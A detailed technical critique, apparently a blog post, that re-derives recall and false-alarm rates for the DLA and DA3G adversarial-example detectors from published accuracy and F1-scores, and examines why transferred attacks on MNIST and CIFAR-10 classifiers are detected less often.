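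In his thesis, Sperl tests each alarm model on one pool of all the attacks, including transferred examples, and again reports that it successfully detects attack methods it was not trained on. The pool has the same problem because it also includes the attack the alarm model was trained on.

Pooling many attacks also makes a high F1-score easy to get. With five attack sets and one benign set, all the same size, a detector that flags every input scores 0.909. In the preprint's pooled test, the five KerasExC alarm models score between 0.740 and 0.849. If that pool has roughly the same composition, all five score lower than a detector that flags every input. They may still be more useful than such a detector because they raise fewer false alarms, but an F1-score of 0.84 on this pool is not evidence that a model detects attacks well.

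C&W remains the main counterexample. Sperl and colleagues call unknown attacks detectable, but in the same discussion they observe that C&W on ResNet "can only be detected by the alarm model especially created for this purpose".

DA3G, the newer detector in Sperl's thesis, also uses an alarm model, but its input is the target's gradients instead of its activations. When Sperl trained DA3G on DeepFool and C&W and tested it on PGD, the AUC was between 0.45 and 0.66 on six targets, where 0.5 is guessing. With PGD in the training set, the AUC was at least 0.92. DLA has a similar problem with C&W, which training on the other attacks doesn't prepare it for. Sperl suggests that PGD examples produce almost no gradient for DA3G to use, and recommends training on more than one type of attack.

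My reading of the cross-tests is therefore narrower than the preprint's. 

The tables are evidence that an alarm model can detect close relatives of the attack it was trained on, such as BIM for a model trained on FGSM, but not that it can detect unknown attacks in general. Results on transferred examples are mixed, with the MNIST alarm models still doing fairly well and those for KerasExC doing badly.

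Sperl and colleagues also use the transfer results to support a workaround for targets without dense layers, which DLA needs. They propose that the defender train a stand-in model with dense layers for the same task and attach the alarm model to that. An attacker would still aim at the real target, so every attack would be a transferred one for the stand-in. The defender can therefore expect the lower scores for transferred examples, unless they train the alarm model differently. Many of the attacks would also fail to fool the stand-in, and DLA's filter removes such images from training.

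### Missing details

In the preprint's transferred set, the attacker makes adversarial images on model A and tries to fool model B with them. The preprint doesn't name the attack method or give the perturbation budget.

This makes the drop harder to interpret. The PGD alarm model on LeNet scores 0.991 on direct PGD examples but 0.760 on transferred examples. If the transferred images came from FGSM, BIM or PGD, practically the whole drop would be due to the change of model. If they came from C&W, the attack method alone could account for it, since the same alarm model scores only 0.615 on direct C&W examples. If they came from a mixture of attacks, both the method and the change of model could contribute.

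Each score also appears to come from a single alarm model, and a second one trained from a different random start might score differently. The standard deviations in Sperl's thesis measure variation across batches of test images, not training runs, and the only transferred results among them are for two extra MNIST targets. His DA3G experiments include three runs each. The AUC hardly varied on familiar attacks, but on PGD examples that the detector hadn't trained for, the standard deviation reached 0.07 on one target. If alarm models are similarly unstable on unfamiliar inputs, the difference between 0.651 and 0.658 on ResNet is too small to be meaningful, but the difference between 0.760 and 0.905 on LeNet is probably real.

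Sperl and colleagues don't report how many transferred examples survived the filter. We can narrow down the number from the accuracy and F1-score they published for the same test, because only certain mixes of benign and adversarial images are compatible with both.

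## How many transferred examples do the alarm models miss?

On average, the single-attack alarm models miss about 25% of transferred examples on each MNIST target, 39% on ResNet and 58% on KerasExC. On direct examples of their own attack, they miss 1% on MNIST, 14% on ResNet and 17% on KerasExC. Sperl and colleagues published the rates for direct examples but not for transferred ones. The recall figures for transferred examples below, and the adversarial shares that go with them, are calculated from the published scores.

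### Getting recall out of two other scores

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) classes accuracy, like F1, as a measure that changes with the mix of benign and adversarial images in the test set.

To calculate recall from accuracy and F1, we need one more number, such as the false-alarm rate $r$. Sperl and colleagues report $r$ for every alarm model, measured on the benign test images. An alarm model classifies each image separately, so its output for a benign image doesn't depend on which attacks are in the test set. This means $r$ is the same in the transferred test if the benign images are the same. Sperl and colleagues don't state in the preprint that they are, so we assume it.

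Let $a$ be the accuracy, $F$ the F1-score and $E = 1 - a$ the share of images that the alarm model gets wrong. Write TP, FP and FN as shares of the whole test set instead of counts. Since $E = FP + FN$, the definition of F1 becomes $F = 2TP / (2TP + E)$, and solving for TP gives

$$TP = \frac{F E}{2(1 - F)}.$$

The benign images make up $1 - p$ of the test set, so $FP = r(1 - p)$. Every attack is either caught or missed, which means that $p = TP + FN = TP + E - r(1 - p)$. Rearranging,

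$$p = \frac{TP + E - r}{1 - r}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{p}.$$

In an example from Baygin and colleagues, the detector has 80 true positives, 20 false negatives, 90 false positives and 810 true negatives, which gives an accuracy of 0.890, an F1-score of 0.593 and a false-alarm rate of 0.100. The formulas correctly recover the adversarial share of 0.100 and the recall of 0.80 from those three scores alone.

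Other researchers have used similar reconstructions to look for mistakes in published work. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) applied one to 2,456 results, about a third of which had too little information to check. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, test whether any set of counts could have produced a paper's scores. They treat a published 0.945 as any value from 0.9445 to 0.9455, and the rounding ranges below follow the same rule.

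### The FGSM alarm model, worked in full

On LeNet's transferred set, the FGSM alarm model has an accuracy of 0.924 and an F1-score of 0.839. Its false-alarm rate is 0.02. So $E = 0.076$, and

$$TP = \frac{0.839 \times 0.076}{2 \times 0.161} = 0.198, \qquad p = \frac{0.198 + 0.076 - 0.02}{0.98} = 0.259, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{0.198}{0.259} = 0.76.$$

About a quarter of the test images are transferred adversarial examples, and the alarm model misses 24% of them, a recall of 0.76. Because the three published figures are rounded, that recall could be anywhere between 0.75 and 0.78. On direct FGSM examples, the model's recall was 1.00 to two decimals.

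On KerasExC, the accuracy is 0.639, the F1-score 0.578 and the false-alarm rate 0.19:

$$TP = \frac{0.578 \times 0.361}{2 \times 0.422} = 0.247, \qquad p = \frac{0.247 + 0.361 - 0.19}{0.81} = 0.516, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{0.247}{0.516} = 0.48.$$

The alarm model missed about one in eight direct examples (a recall of 0.87) and more than half of the transferred ones.

The formula for TP has $1 - F$ in the denominator, so when F1 is close to 1, a change in its third decimal changes the result a lot. The formulas would therefore be useless for recovering LeNet's recall on direct FGSM examples, where F1 is 0.988. This comparison uses the published recalls for direct examples of an alarm model's own attack.

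### All twenty alarm models

In each cell, the recall on direct examples of the alarm model's own attack comes before the arrow, and the recovered recall on transferred examples comes after it:

| Alarm model trained on | LeNet | KerasExM | KerasExC | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.00 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.67 | 0.87 → 0.48 | 0.86 → 0.59 |
| BIM | 0.99 → 0.65 | 0.99 → 0.67 | 0.86 → 0.41 | 0.88 → 0.57 |
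| PGD | 0.99 → 0.63 | 1.00 → 0.64 | 0.85 → 0.43 | 0.87 → 0.55 |
| DeepFool | 0.99 → 0.79 | 0.99 → 0.81 | 0.87 → 0.42 | 0.89 → 0.61 |
| C&W | 0.98 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.72 → 0.35 | 0.78 → 0.75 |
| *Mean* | 0.99 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.75 | 0.83 → 0.42 | 0.86 → 0.61 |

Recall is lower on transferred examples than on direct attacks in all twenty cases. The PGD alarm model on LeNet misses 1% of direct attacks and 37% of transferred ones. Its drop in F1, from 0.991 to 0.760, can make this look much less serious than it is. Recall barely changes for the C&W alarm model on ResNet, but that model also flags 37% of benign images.

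With transferred examples, nineteen of the twenty alarm models have a higher miss rate than false-alarm rate. The exception is again C&W on ResNet. This weakens the preprint's case for using DLA in security-sensitive systems against outside attackers, because it recommended DLA for erring towards false alarms.

Alarm models trained on attacks other than C&W miss a larger share of direct C&W examples than of transferred examples. Applying the formulas to the direct C&W scores gives recalls of 45% to 74% for LeNet's four such models, compared with 63% to 79% on transferred examples. On KerasExC, the recalls are 30% to 37% on direct C&W examples and 41% to 48% on transferred ones.

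Alarm models trained on C&W catch more transferred examples than those trained on PGD, but they also raise more false alarms, which may explain some of the difference. On LeNet, the C&W model catches 90% of transferred examples with 3% false alarms, and the PGD model catches 63% with 1%. If the alarm scores of benign and adversarial images follow two bell curves of equal width, allowing the PGD model 3% false alarms would raise its recall to about 78% (84% at most, given that the 1% is rounded). The same adjustment on KerasExM would raise the PGD model's recall from 64% to about 79%, still well below the C&W model's 93%. On ResNet, allowing the PGD model the C&W model's 37% false alarms would raise its recall from 55% to about 72%, almost level with the C&W model's 75%. So training on C&W probably does help on MNIST, but on ResNet most of its apparent advantage comes from raising more alarms.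 These estimates depend on the bell-curve assumption, and nobody has published the actual distributions.

### Can the assumption be checked?

The formulas also give the adversarial share, $p$, which can be used to test whether the false-alarm rates apply to the transferred test. All five alarm models for a target should have faced the same transferred set, so each should give the same $p$. Their false-alarm rates are quite different, from 0.22 to 0.37 on ResNet, so if the rates didn't apply, the five values of $p$ would probably differ too.

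They hardly scatter at all:

| Target | Adversarial share from the five alarm models | Always-alarm score | F1 of the five alarm models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.259 to 0.265 | 0.41 to 0.42 | 0.760 to 0.905 |
| KerasExM | 0.301 to 0.306 | 0.46 to 0.47 | 0.773 to 0.933 |
| KerasExC | 0.516 to 0.521 | 0.68 | 0.449 to 0.578 |
| ResNet | 0.598 to 0.603 | 0.75 | 0.651 to 0.753 |

A test set with a known composition gives another check. Sperl and colleagues made about as many direct C&W examples as there are benign test images, so $p$ should be close to 0.5. LeNet's four other alarm models give values from 0.498 to 0.502.

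We can also infer something about the missing details of the transfer experiment from the shares. If the benign part is the full set of 10,000 test images, LeNet's transferred set contains roughly 3,500 adversarial images and KerasExM's roughly 4,350, which is plausible because the tester discards images that fail to fool the target. But KerasExC's set would contain about 10,800 and ResNet's about 15,000, and one attack with one setting can't produce 15,000 adversarial images from 10,000 originals.

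Either the tester used fewer benign images, or the transferred set contains several altered versions of some photographs. I lean towards the second explanation, because Sperl and colleagues already had five attacks for each substitute and could have transferred all the results. If so, the transferred set mixes attack methods, and some of the missed images may be hard to detect because of the method rather than the change of model.

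Still, another oddity in the ResNet results makes me less sure of this. In the preprint's pooled test of all attacks, the recovered share of adversarial examples on KerasExC is about 0.83, which fits five attack sets and one benign set of equal size. (At that share, always raising the alarm would score 0.909, and all five single-attack alarm models on KerasExC score lower than that in the pooled test.) On ResNet the pooled share is only about 0.67. Sperl and colleagues put ResNet's test sets together differently in some way that the paper doesn't explain.

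### Separating missed attacks from the test mix

With recall and the false-alarm rate in hand, we can recompute F1 for any adversarial share we like. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the same correction under the name "calibrated F1". For a test set that is half adversarial, it reduces to

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{recall}}{1 + \text{recall} + r}.$$

For the FGSM alarm model on LeNet, this gives $1.528 / 1.784 = 0.856$. The published score on transferred examples is 0.839, and the score on direct examples was 0.988. The smaller share of attacks explains about 0.02 of this 0.149 drop, and the missed attacks explain the remaining 0.13.

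The correction makes almost no difference on KerasExC, where the transferred set is already close to balanced. The FGSM score changes only from 0.578 to 0.574. On ResNet, the correction lowers the scores because attacks make up 60% of the test set, which had raised them. The FGSM score falls from 0.674 to 0.645.

It also removes the one apparent exception to the general decline, the C&W alarm model on ResNet. At an equal share, its score on transferred examples would be 0.708 instead of 0.753, below its 0.727 on direct ones. The improvement came from the test mix, and the alarm model detected a slightly smaller fraction of the transferred attacks than of the direct ones.

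### Why a score below the always-alarm line isn't worthless

All ten MNIST alarm models score well above the always-alarm score. On CIFAR-10, nine of the ten score below it, and C&W on ResNet roughly matches it. These nine have still learned something useful about transferred examples.

The FGSM alarm model on KerasExC, for example, has a recall of 0.48 and a false-alarm rate of 0.19, so it catches two and a half times as many attacks as it would by flagging 19% of images at random. Adversarial images make up 52% of its test set, 73% of the images it flags and 41% of the images it passes, so an alarm from this model is evidence of an attack, though not strong evidence.

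F1 hides this because it gives no credit for passing a benign image. To match the always-alarm score, a detector needs

$$\text{recall} \ge p + (1 - p)\, r.$$

A detector does better than random flagging if its recall is greater than $r$. On KerasExC, the FGSM alarm model's recall is 0.48, which is above the 0.19 needed to beat random flagging but below the 0.61 needed to match the always-alarm score. Even a detector with no false alarms would fall below the always-alarm score if it caught less than 52% of the attacks.

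*Never mind the metrics* (2022) shows this geometrically. On a plot of recall against the false-alarm rate, all detectors with the same F1-score lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the adversarial share $p$. The line through the always-alarm detector has slope $1 - p$, so as attacks become more common, it gets flatter and a larger region of informative detectors lies below it.

Recall minus the false-alarm rate, which Baygin and colleagues list as informedness, is a better summary here. It is zero for any detector that flags at random, including one that flags everything, and it doesn't depend on the proportion of adversarial images in the test set. The FGSM alarm model on KerasExC has an informedness of 0.68 on direct examples and 0.29 on transferred ones. The C&W model on KerasExC is the worst of the twenty, at 0.11, because it catches only 35% of transferred examples and flags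 24% of benign images. That is better than chance, but I doubt anyone would deploy it.

The CIFAR-10 alarm models are still not practical. Suppose that 10,000 honest users and 100 transfer attackers each submit one image to KerasExC. The FGSM alarm model would catch 48 of the attacks, miss 52 and raise 1,900 false alarms. Flagging every image would catch all 100 attacks but also send 10,000 ordinary images to the human expert. The better option depends on how much harm a missed attack would do and how much the expert's time costs, and F1 doesn't measure either.

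### Misses or false alarms?

All of these recalls use the false-alarm rates from the preprint, not those from the thesis, where Sperl seems to have swapped precision and recall. His precision column for CIFAR-10 also suggests a swap, since it matches the preprint's recall to two decimal places in all ten cases.

F1 and accuracy alone can't show whether a detector has more misses or more false alarms, because both scores stay the same if the two counts are swapped. But the direct test sets are about half adversarial. F1 is higher than accuracy exactly when there are more true positives than true negatives, which on a balanced set means fewer misses than false alarms. This is true of nine of the ten CIFAR-10 alarm models. The exception is C&W on KerasExC, with an F1-score of 0.733 and an accuracy of 0.739. It is also the only one for which the preprint reports more misses (28%) than false alarms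 (24%). The thesis has the two rates the wrong way round in this case too, with 25% misses and 27% false alarms.

The transferred sets provide a separate test of the false-alarm rates that doesn't require knowing the adversarial share in advance. The five alarm models should have been run on the same images, so the shares calculated from them should agree, apart from rounding. With the thesis's rates, the shares range from 0.500 to 0.544 on KerasExC and from 0.637 to 0.662 on ResNet, which is too wide for rounding to explain. The range is about ten times as wide as with the preprint's rates on KerasExC, and about five times as wide on ResNet, so the preprint's rates are very probably correct.

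The main result doesn't depend on this. With the thesis's rates, the FGSM alarm model on KerasExC would catch 45% of transferred examples and 82% of direct ones, instead of 48% and 87%. On LeNet it would catch 74% of transferred examples instead of 76%, compared with 98% of direct ones.

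## Why might a perturbation made on another model leave a different trace?

An attack on a substitute follows the substitute's gradients, which only partly agree with the target's. The resulting perturbation may fool the target but change its activations less than a direct attack would, or change them differently. Sperl and colleagues measured neither effect and don't explain the lower scores in their preprint, so any explanation is still a hypothesis. But their results do rule out the simplest explanation, that a transferred example is just a weaker version of a direct one.

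### Why examples transfer at all

One explanation for transfer is that images contain patterns that help to predict the class but are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them. As an invented example, a texture might be slightly more common in photographs of frogs than of ships. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) calls these patterns "non-robust features". Two models trained on separate samples of the same kind of image will probably learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that exploits them on one model will often work on the other.

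To test this, the researchers made training sets in which only the non-robust features still predicted the classes of ordinary images. They trained different architectures on this data and used accuracy on ordinary test images to measure how much each had learned. The more accurate an architecture was, the more often adversarial examples from the original model transferred to it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) dispute part of this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, where they found that non-robust features are useful to models trained on labelled images but much less so to models that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They regard the features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. Whether the features are real or shortcuts matters little for the alarm-model experiments, because the targets and substitutes all learned from labels,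 and two such models can share a shortcut as easily as a real feature. But the finding suggests that examples might transfer less well between models trained in different ways.

The faint patterns may not be entirely separate from the ones people see. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), robust and non-robust features are entangled, and an attacker can use this to make examples that push other models towards a chosen wrong class.

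Shared features explain why transfer is possible but not how far a transferred example moves the target. For that, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, offer a simple formula. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss at some image and $\hat g$ the gradient of the substitute's loss at the same image. For small changes, a perturbation $\delta$ raises the target's loss by about $\delta^\top g$. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ and access only to the substitute will take a step of length $\varepsilon$ along $\hat g$, which raises the target's loss by

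$$\varepsilon \, \frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \varepsilon \, \|g\|_2 \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A direct step of the same length would raise it by $\varepsilon \|g\|_2$. To this approximation, then, the transferred step does a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the damage.

FGSM, BIM and PGD limit the change to each pixel instead, so the fraction is slightly different. In a single step of FGSM, changing a pixel helps the attack if the two gradients have the same sign there and hurts it if they don't. If the signs agree on pixels that carry a share $s$ of the target gradient's total absolute size, the transferred step achieves $2s - 1$ of the direct effect. For example, when $s$ is 0.8, the fraction is 0.6.

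Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on several kinds of classifier, including small neural networks, trained to tell handwritten eights from nines. They trained each target on 5,900 digits and each substitute on a different 5,900, and repeated the experiment ten times. When the gradients of a substitute and its target were better aligned, the two models produced more similar perturbations, and transferred attacks came closer to the success of direct ones.

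The target's gradient size and the substitute's complexity mattered as well as alignment. Among targets of the same type, those with larger gradients were easier to fool. Simpler, more strongly regularised substitutes worked better on average. A complicated substitute can have a bumpy loss surface, so the attack may stop at a peak that doesn't exist on the target. The simpler substitutes remained effective with only a fifth of the training data.

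### Adversarially trained substitutes

More recent studies of adversarially trained substitutes have produced partly conflicting results. Awad and colleagues found that these substitutes had a small advantage over ordinary ones against ordinary ImageNet targets, and a much larger advantage against hardened targets. The hardened targets' average accuracy was 48.09% on examples from ordinary substitutes and 13.16% on examples from adversarially trained ones.

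In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tried nine attacks across 181 models and found that attacks worked best when the substitute and target were both defended or both ordinary. On CIFAR-10, attacks made on ordinary substitutes raised the error rate of ordinary targets by 71 percentage points on average, compared with 15 to 22 points for attacks made on the three defended substitutes. Against defended targets, the increase was 2.5 points with ordinary substitutes and 7 to 9 with defended ones. The pattern on ImageNet was the same, with smaller effects.

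In both studies, a hardened substitute worked better against a hardened target. Their results differ for ordinary targets, possibly because Awad and colleagues used one attack with a budget of 16 grey levels, while Fenaux and colleagues used nine other attacks and allowed only 4 grey levels on ImageNet. The choice of attack matters. One of the nine, LGV, trains the substitute further before attacking it. With LGV, two of the three defended substitutes worked almost as well against ordinary CIFAR-10 targets as undefended substitutes did. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training undoes the substitute's defence.

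Neither study measured whether a detector would catch the examples. A substitute whose examples transfer better could even make them easier to detect, if they fall further inside the wrong class on the target model.

### A linear example

Some made-up numbers show what "further into the wrong class" means. Define the target's margin as its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so that the target is right when the margin is positive. Suppose an image has a margin of 1, the margin falls by 1 for every unit moved in the worst direction, and the attacker takes a step of length 2. If the cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.6, then

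$$\text{direct: } 1 - 2 = -1, \qquad \text{transferred: } 1 - 2 \times 0.6 = -0.2.$$

Both examples fool the target, but the transferred one has barely crossed the boundary.

By Pythagoras, a transferred step of length 2 that moves 1.2 in the target's worst direction also moves $\sqrt{2^2 - 1.2^2} = 1.6$ at right angles to it. This sideways movement doesn't affect the margin, but it may well affect the activations. KerasExC's alarm model receives 522 activations, which can change in many ways that have nothing to do with the final answer. So the transferred example ends closer to the boundary than the direct one, and it has also been pushed sideways.

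Consider the distance to the boundary first, and imagine an alarm model that sees only the margin, and only roughly. Its readings scatter around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. All benign images have a margin of 1, and training puts the alarm threshold halfway between the benign and adversarial averages. DeepFool overshoots the boundary by 2%, so its examples end at −0.02. The detection rates are then:

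| Alarm model trained on | Examples end at | Alarm below | Own attack caught | Transferred examples caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full direct step | −1 | 0 | 98% | 66% | 2% |
| DeepFool | −0.02 | 0.49 | 85% | 92% | 15% |

With full steps, an alarm model trains only on adversarial examples deep in the wrong class, so it learns a threshold too low to catch a transferred example at −0.2. DeepFool's examples stop close to the boundary, so training on them moves the threshold up towards the benign images. The same should be true of C&W with $\kappa = 0$. This suggests that alarm models trained on minimal-change attacks should do better on transferred examples but raise more false alarms, a hypothesis that Sperl and colleagues do not propose.

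### Checking it against the scores

On LeNet, KerasExM and ResNet, the C&W alarm model scores highest on transferred examples and the DeepFool model comes second, as the hypothesis predicts. On KerasExC, DeepFool comes third and C&W last.

Three targets out of four is only weak support, because the hypothesis was formed after the scores were known. DeepFool's lead over FGSM is also very small on two of the three targets (0.018 on LeNet and 0.012 on ResNet), so most of the evidence comes from C&W. The higher false-alarm rates of the C&W models also fit the hypothesis. In the toy model, a threshold closer to the benign images causes both the extra false alarms and the better detection.

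However, the toy model also implies that the DeepFool alarm model should catch at least as many transferred examples as DeepFool ones, which is clearly wrong. If Sperl and colleagues applied their own filter to the test set, every transferred example in it fools the target and so has crossed the boundary. DeepFool's examples barely cross it, so transferred ones can hardly be closer to the benign side. Yet on LeNet, the DeepFool alarm model catches 99% of DeepFool examples and only about 79% of transferred ones. Recall also falls for the other DeepFool models and for the C&W models, though only slightly for C&W on ResNet.

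Results on direct attacks also suggest that ending close to the boundary is not enough to hide an example. On CIFAR-10, alarm models trained on FGSM score about as well on DeepFool, whose examples end close to the boundary, as on FGSM.

Distance from the boundary might still explain some of the missed attacks, and perhaps why the C&W models do relatively well, but it can't explain everything. Something else must make transferred examples look unfamiliar, and the sideways part of the perturbation is an obvious candidate.

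### Other explanations

The detectors may have learned to recognize traces of one attack method, while the transferred examples were made with a different method. This is hard to rule out because the method used to make the transferred set is unknown, particularly if the set contains many Carlini-Wagner (C&W) examples.

The linear example gives a reason to doubt that C&W made up much of the set. Suppose the attacker runs DeepFool on a substitute that also has a margin of 1. The step has length 1.02 and moves the target by only $1.02 \times 0.6 \approx 0.61$, so the target still classifies the image correctly. A C&W example with $\kappa = 0$ would fail in the same way. Demontis and colleagues likewise note that attacks designed for high confidence transfer better than those designed to make the smallest change.

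If Sperl and colleagues transferred examples from all five attacks and kept the successful ones, most of those kept should come from FGSM, BIM and PGD. On MNIST, alarm models trained on one of these three attacks detect the other two almost perfectly, so most of the drop in detecting transferred examples would have to come from the change of model.

A perturbation made on another model may also differ in size. Size can vary a lot between attacks. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), C&W perturbations on CIFAR-10 had an average $\ell_2$ length of about 0.33, whereas changing every pixel value by 8 grey levels out of 255 gives a length of about 1.74. Size can also depend on the substitute model. Demontis and colleagues had to perturb digits more to fool simple models than complicated ones.

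Perturbation size is a poor explanation for the FGSM alarm models if the transferred examples came from FGSM with the same budget. FGSM changes each pixel by the full budget whichever model supplies the gradient, so direct and transferred perturbations are practically the same size. Size could still matter if the attacker used a larger, unreported budget to make the examples transfer.

Keeping only successful transfers may also select unusual images. With a cosine of 0.6 and a step of 2, the target misclassifies an image only if its original margin was below 1.2. With a cosine of 0.3, the limit falls to 0.6. A poorly aligned substitute therefore succeeds mainly on images that were already near the target's decision boundary, such as a badly written four that looks like a nine. Direct attacks usually succeed on nearly every image, so the alarm model's training set contains far more clear-cut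 images.

This effect could be large on MNIST. The accuracy and F1-scores imply only about 3,500 successful transfers on LeNet, out of 10,000 test digits that the attacker could have altered by up to five methods. If ambiguous digits produce ambiguous activations, an alarm model might miss their adversarial versions whichever model the perturbation was made on. It might also raise more false alarms on the original digits, and looking for these would be a useful check.

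### Marks of the source model

Yao and colleagues provide the best reason to think that the source model itself matters. They tried to work out from an adversarial example what kind of model the attacker had used to make it. They varied four properties of the source model: its architecture (three ResNets and two VGG networks), convolutional filter size, activation function and the share of its weights set to zero. This gave $5 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 135$ models, which they attacked with seven methods, including FGSM, PGD and C&W, using CIFAR-10 test images.

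They then trained a separate network to predict the four properties, using 80% of the images for training and the rest for testing. This network received only the altered image or the perturbation and had no access to the source model. Yao and colleagues report that it could recover the properties on unseen images. In a transfer attack, it could identify the properties of the substitute rather than those of the target, because an image doesn't change when the attacker shows it to a different model.

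A single-attack alarm model could easily come to rely on such marks. All of its adversarial training examples were made on the target, so any mark peculiar to perturbations made on that target appears in every adversarial example and in no benign image. A transferred example would carry the substitute's marks instead.

Yao and colleagues' result shows that the perturbation contains information about its source model, but not that DLA uses it. Their network took the image or the perturbation as input, while the alarm model receives only the target's dense-layer activations. The target's earlier layers could remove most of the source model's marks before they reach the dense layers. A network trained specifically to distinguish source models may also use features that an alarm model never needed to learn.

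### An experiment that could tell them apart

The explanations make different predictions once the original image, the attack method and the amount of damage to the target are all held fixed. A tester could take images for which both a direct and a transferred FGSM perturbation fool the target, and give the alarm model four versions of each. In the numbers of the linear example, these would be:

| Version | Length of step | Target's margin | Sideways part |
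|---|---|---|---|
| Full direct step | 2 | −1 | none |
| Shortened direct step | 1.2 | −0.2 | none |
| Shortened direct step plus random noise | 2 | −0.2 | 1.6, random |
| Transferred step | 2 | −0.2 | 1.6, from the substitute |

If the detector catches the full direct perturbations but misses the shortened ones, the distance past the decision boundary matters. If detection drops further when noise is added, the detector is sensitive to extra sideways change in general. If it catches the noisy version but misses the transferred one, the particular direction that came from the substitute model must be responsible. All four versions share the same originals and attack method, so neither the filter nor a method's signature could produce these differences.

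In a real network, the tester would have to find the shortened step by trial, because the margin doesn't fall linearly with step size, and recheck it after adding the noise. Random noise in 3,072 dimensions is almost at right angles to any given gradient, so to a first approximation it should change the margin little. It would also be better to compare the detector's probabilities than its yes-or-no answers, since a small shift in probability near the threshold can produce a large change in recall.

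To measure the effect of the filter separately, a tester could split the original images by whether their transferred versions fooled the target, then run the detector only on direct examples made from each group. If the detector misses more attacks on the images whose transferred versions succeeded, the filter has selected images that are hard for the detector even when the attack is direct.

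## Does training on transferred or mixed examples help?

Training on transferred or mixed examples helps on MNIST. An alarm model trained on transferred examples, or on all the attack methods together, detects roughly 93% to 97% of transferred examples and flags only 2% to 3% of benign images. On CIFAR-10, much of the improvement comes from raising more alarms overall, including false ones, and on ResNet, training on transferred examples alone did not help.

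Besides the five single-attack alarm models, Sperl and colleagues trained two more for each target. The transfer-trained alarm model learned from transferred examples only, and the combined alarm model from all the attack methods together. These are their F1-scores on transferred examples:

| Target | Single-attack alarm models (mean) | Transfer-trained | Combined | Always-alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
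| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.827 | 0.926 | 0.931 | 0.42 |
| KerasExM (MNIST) | 0.832 | 0.943 | 0.947 | 0.47 |
| KerasExC (CIFAR-10) | 0.528 | 0.732 | 0.754 | 0.68 |
| ResNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.685 | 0.670 | 0.791 | 0.75 |

The preprint has no false-alarm rates for the new models. However, the single-attack alarm models already gave the adversarial share of each transferred set, and once the share is known, accuracy and F1 determine both error rates. In each cell below, the share of transferred examples caught comes first and the share of benign images flagged comes second:

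| Target | FGSM alarm model | Transfer-trained | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 76% / 2% | 93% / 3% | 95% / 3% |
| KerasExM | 67% / 1% | 93% / 2% | 97% / 3% |
| KerasExC | 48% / 19% | 78% / 38% | 92% / 56% |
| ResNet | 59% / 24% | 57% / 20% | 81% / 35% |

Rounding in the published scores could move the new MNIST recalls by two or three percentage points. The CIFAR-10 figures are more certain, and we can check them against the scores on direct attacks. For example, the combined model's scores on direct FGSM and direct C&W examples both imply that it flags about 57% of KerasExC's benign images, and its score on transferred examples implies almost the same rate.

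The gain on MNIST looks smaller when compared with the best single-attack model. The C&W alarm models already caught 90% and 93% of transferred examples with 3% false alarms, so a defender could get most of the benefit without a substitute model. The transfer-trained models do perform well across attacks on MNIST, though. They score 0.921 and 0.910 on direct C&W examples, compared with 0.615 to 0.850 for the alarm models trained on the other four attacks.

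### The failure on ResNet

The transfer-trained model for ResNet misses 43% of transferred examples, about as many as most of the single-attack models do, even though it trained only on transferred examples. It does no better on direct examples. Its F1-score is 0.614 on FGSM, about 0.59 on BIM, PGD and DeepFool, and 0.440 on C&W. It catches about half of the examples from each attack except C&W, where it catches a third.

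The training and test examples apparently came from the same substitute, KerasExC, so an unfamiliar source model can't be the reason. The alarm model may have underfitted, or it may have had few attacks to learn from. ResNet classified all its training images correctly, and a transferred perturbation is probably less likely to fool it on a photograph it has memorised than on a new one. An alarm model trained on few attacks will lean towards "benign", which would fit the fairly low false-alarm rate. Sperl and colleagues don't report the size of the training set, so this is a guess.

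In his thesis, Sperl tests the same kind of model on a pool of all the attacks, where it scores 0.57 on ResNet. He concludes that defenders should train on adversarial examples made specifically for the model they want to protect. As a warning against relying on transferred examples alone, this is sensible, but it rests on one bad result out of four. On KerasExC, the transfer-trained model catches 86% to 87% of direct FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool examples, about as many as the alarm models trained on those attacks. (It also flags about twice as many benign images.)

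Elsewhere in the thesis, Sperl recommends adding transferred examples to the training data to prepare for outside attackers. A defender can follow both recommendations by using both kinds of example. *GraphRectify* (2026) instead fits the detector to the protected model by training it on one network and then adapting it to another.

A more serious limitation, which also affects the good results, is that each target had only one substitute, so the defender always trained on examples from the same substitute the attacker used. A real attacker might use any of thousands of models. If perturbations carry marks of their source model, as Yao and colleagues' work suggests, a transfer-trained alarm model could learn the marks of one substitute and miss examples made on another. The scores of 0.926 and 0.943 are therefore best read as what a defender can achieve after correctly guessing the attacker's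 substitute.

Sperl and colleagues also transferred their existing adversarial MNIST digits to a capsule network and an LSTM (a recurrent network), and trained alarm models for both. The F1-scores are 1.000 for the capsule network and 0.968 for the LSTM in the preprint, but 0.94 and 0.93 in the thesis. This is a little more evidence that the success on MNIST extends to other architectures, but these tests don't appear to include an unfamiliar substitute either.

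### Better detection, or more alarms?

On KerasExC, the combined model has a higher F1-score than the transfer-trained model, 0.754 against 0.732. The combined model detects 92% of transferred examples and flags 56% of benign images, a gap of 36 percentage points. The transfer-trained model detects 78% and flags 38%, a gap of 40 points. The combined model has the higher F1-score despite its smaller gap because slightly more than half of the test set is adversarial and F1 does not count benign images that are correctly passed.

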